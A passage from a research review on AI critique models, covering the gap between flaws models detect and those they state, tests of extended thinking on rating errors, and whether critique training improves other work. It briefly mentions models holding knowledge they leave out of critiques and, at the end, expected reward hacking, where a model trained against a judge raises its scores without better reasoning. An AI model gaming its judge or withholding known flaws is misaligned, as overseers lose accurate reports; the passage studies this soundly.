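For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk as the models grew, so there was no general trend.

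The gap is an imperfect measure of unspoken knowledge. A model might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor, and reject a summary for that reason without noticing a particular flaw. It could also rightly distrust an obfuscated argument without knowing which step is wrong. In both cases the model has no unstated objection to express. The gap is also biased in the other direction, because a critic can suggest a flaw it isn't sure about and rely on the person to reject it if it isn't real. Saunders and colleagues expected the critic's advantage from this to be small for large models.

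The human ratings of the summaries were another weak point, since people miss flaws. Without help, raters found at least one flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries. When shown up to eight model-written critiques, they found flaws in 78% and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Some of those extra flaws could have been false alarms that people believed. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked some writers to produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The writers judged a similar share of objections valid, 73% without critiques and 71% with them. The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of invalid objections.

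Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer flaws. People judged less than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be flawless, compared with over 30% of the best models' summaries. However, people rated the best model's critiques helpful much less often than human-written ones.

Later experiments with other designs have found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it. In FindTheFlaws, GPT-4o judged science solutions about as well as o3-mini but was clearly worse at naming the errors. The critics that Google DeepMind trained with an answer key learned to recognise wrong solutions more easily than they learned to convince the judge, although this could also be because the judge was noisy or rarely changed its verdicts. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, the gap was small,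 since the judge did almost as well as the critic.

### Whether extended thinking helps

If a model gives an inaccurate rating because it hasn't thought long enough, more reasoning should help. Many models can now reason at length in private before replying, which developers call extended thinking. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared the ranking errors of ten pairs of models in which only one model used extended thinking.

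| Pair | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
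| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The average improvement was about 0.001, much smaller than the margin of error of about 0.02 on each figure.

A year later, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported a clearer benefit from having models reason before giving a number. Reasoning first reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050, and the smaller Qwen 3.6-27B's error by 8%.

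The two results are compatible because the tests compared different things. The models in the 2025 test wrote out their reasoning even without extended thinking. Claude Opus 4, for example, discussed the failed Aunt Dahlia objection one scale at a time before rating it. The 2025 test therefore measured whether private reasoning adds anything to reasoning the model already writes down, while the 2026 test measured whether any reasoning is better than none.

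The 2026 evaluation was also small and gave no confidence intervals. It averaged three reasoned ratings for each critique, so a user who asks for only one may see less benefit. If a model rates a good critique 0.6 on average and a weaker one 0.5, and each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single pair of ratings will put the critiques in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging three ratings per critique reduces this to about 11%. The researchers also reduced random variation in the ratings made without reasoning, so averaging doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, but the figure of 0.050 is for three reasoned ratings combined.

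Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia shows one reason why more writing may not help. The objection fails because the premise describes what someone believes. Opus 4 stated this fact about the premise in its analysis, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief, and called the objection excellent. A longer analysis could easily have repeated the mistake.

The later result could mean that newer models reason better about philosophical questions, but nobody has published the 2025 comparison for Opus 4.8. The Conceptual Reasoning Index can't be used to test this explanation either, because it runs every model at its highest effort setting.

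### Whether practice at critique improves other work

Some researchers train models on critique to improve the models' answers to ordinary problems. Yubo Wang, Xiang Yue and Wenhu Chen argued in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) that learning to critique is more effective than learning to imitate. *Critique-Coder* pursues a similar aim by rewarding correct verdicts.

A model that improves after such training may have learned to look for flaws and now catches its own, or it may have learned from information in the critiques. Critiques written by a stronger model often include correct steps and answers that the student could not have produced. A fair comparison would train another copy of the student on the same information in a different form, such as worked solutions by the same strong model. Verdict rewards provide less outside information, since each example adds only a "right" or "wrong" label.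 A fair comparison for them would use the same problems and labels to train a model to solve problems directly.

The video caption experiment by Cen and colleagues gives some idea of how much the extra information can matter. Adding expert critiques to the training raised the caption score by 6.2 points, but by only 1.4 points when the critiques lacked suggested fixes. Practice at producing critiques can't explain the gain by itself, because models gained almost nothing from training on critiques that contained false points or came from a model that had not seen the video. However, captions mostly require accurate observation, so the proportions could be quite different for mathematics or philosophy.

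An author model can also improve without practising critique. The one that Kim and colleagues trained learned only from revised texts, and its unaided writing score still rose by roughly three points.

Google DeepMind's debate experiment can't separate two possible causes of the author's higher accuracy, because one model played both author and critic. Kenton and colleagues attribute the improvement to the judge's more accurate rewards, but the model also spent part of its training looking for mistakes in solutions, and that practice may have helped. They found that an untrained critic did not help, which fits both explanations, because the model gets no practice as a critic and the critic may also be worse at exposing flaws to the judge. Training the author and critic as separate models would show how much of the benefit remains without shared practice.

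Gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for gains from critique. Saunders and colleagues found that large models improved their summaries more with a critique than by rewriting them directly, but only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it considered most helpful. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. The critiques were useful, but using the same computing power for more revisions may have improved the summaries more.

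For philosophy, the main experiment has not yet been run. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes training other models with judges like its own, then testing whether those models produce better conceptual reasoning. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major difficulty. A model trained this way will probably get higher scores from the judge whether or not its reasoning improves, so the test needs experts who rate its arguments without knowing which model wrote them. The experts would also have to rate other work, such as arguments for a position or replies to objections, to show that the benefit extends beyond critique.
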